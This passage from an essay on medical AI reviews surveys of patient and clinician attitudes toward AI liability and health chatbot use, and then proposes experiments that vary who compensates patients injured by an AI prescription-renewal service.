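In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41 percent favored sharing it with the manufacturer. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports these figures, but the society ran the survey in November and December 2018 and published it in 2019 as *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*. Fewer than 3 percent of the roughly 24,000 members it contacted replied, and only 20 percent of those who did were using AI, so most were predicting how responsibility would work.

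Clinicians may also disagree with courts about what counts as a mistake. Pathologists interviewed for *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023) distinguished discrepancies, which are ordinary differences of professional opinion, from errors, which fall below the expected standard. They assumed that only errors would lead to liability. AI tools that record every disagreement make that assumption harder to rely on.

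### Saying one thing and doing another

Stated distrust of AI is a poor guide to what people will do. They give up nothing by telling a pollster they distrust it, but avoiding it may mean paying for an appointment, waiting a week or having nobody to ask.

West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four American adults, or more than 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice, based on a late 2025 survey of over 5,500 adults. By February 2026, KFF put the share at about three in ten, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. About eight in ten had sought information from a health professional.

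These totals don't prove that people use tools they distrust, since most users could come from the 42 percent who are open to AI in their care. Users' opinions are better evidence. Only 18 percent of users considered the information highly accurate, according to DHInsights (2026), and one in seven had avoided a medical visit after using AI. Gallup found that 11 percent of recent users had seen advice they thought unsafe.

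Ohio State's poll found that 51 percent had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. Other polls found that far fewer than 51 percent of all adults use AI for health, so Ohio State's figure probably covers only people who use AI.

Using an AI tool despite doubts can be sensible. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash at two in the morning can still ignore the answer or show it to a doctor. More than half of recent users in West Health's survey had used AI to research health questions before or after seeing a doctor, so they still had a clinician to check its advice, much as Gallup's respondents said they wanted.

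TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* describes the health chatbots that leading AI companies launched in early 2026, none of which claims to replace a doctor. Patients' use of such chatbots does not show that they accept the companies' liability terms either, because a patient who never read the terms has not decided that a limit on liability is worth accepting.

### An experiment that would vary the liability rule

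Researchers have varied an AI system's accuracy, oversight and approval. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, varied what help the AI gave a doctor and when. *Use of AI-based tools for healthcare purposes*, a 2020 consumer survey, examined whether people who see more liability problems also see more risk. But the survey compares opinions held by the same people, so it cannot show what would happen if the law changed.

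A direct test would describe the same service to everyone and change only who pays. Suppose an AI renews blood pressure prescriptions without a clinician's review and makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 renewals. Each participant would read one of these statements about patients injured by its mistakes:

- The company pays their full losses and has insurance to cover them.
- The company pays each of them no more than $100.
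- A public fund pays them a fixed amount, and they cannot sue.

A fourth group would read nothing about payment. Participants would then choose between renewal by the AI and renewal by a doctor at several prices, which would show how much they would pay for better protection.

All participants need to see the same error rate because a company's promise to pay may make its product seem safer. A second version of the experiment could leave out the error rate. If the promise attracted many more people in that version than in the first, they would be treating it mainly as a sign of quality. If it had the same effect in both, they would probably value the compensation or the company's willingness to answer for its mistakes.

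Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the share choosing the AI. They should check whether participants understood the rule but keep everyone in the main analysis, to avoid the uneven exclusions in the first chemotherapy experiment.

Real patients would provide better evidence than an online panel. Utah's pilots preserve the right to sue, so a company there could tell a random half of its users about that right in one plain sentence. The other half would see an equally long sentence about something else. Researchers could compare how many in each group finished the renewal and came back three months later. This would measure the effect of knowing the rule. To test the rule itself, the company could offer a random half of its users a guaranteed payment for injuries on top of their existing rights.

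Neither version would show what happens after someone is hurt, which is when a firm would be most likely to lose trust. A follow-up could tell participants that the AI had injured a patient and that the company had either paid in full or relied on its $100 limit, then let them switch to another service. If participants switched at the same rate in both cases, they would be reacting to the injury rather than to the company's refusal to pay in full.

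Hospitals buy scan-reading tools, so researchers should study the preferences of hospital purchasing managers. They could ask managers to choose between pairs of tools that differ in price, accuracy and whether the developer covers the hospital's losses from the tool's mistakes. If managers would pay an extra $20,000 a year for that cover, developers have a commercial reason to offer it. If most would choose the cheaper tool without it, hospitals are unlikely to make developers accept liability, even if patients want them to.
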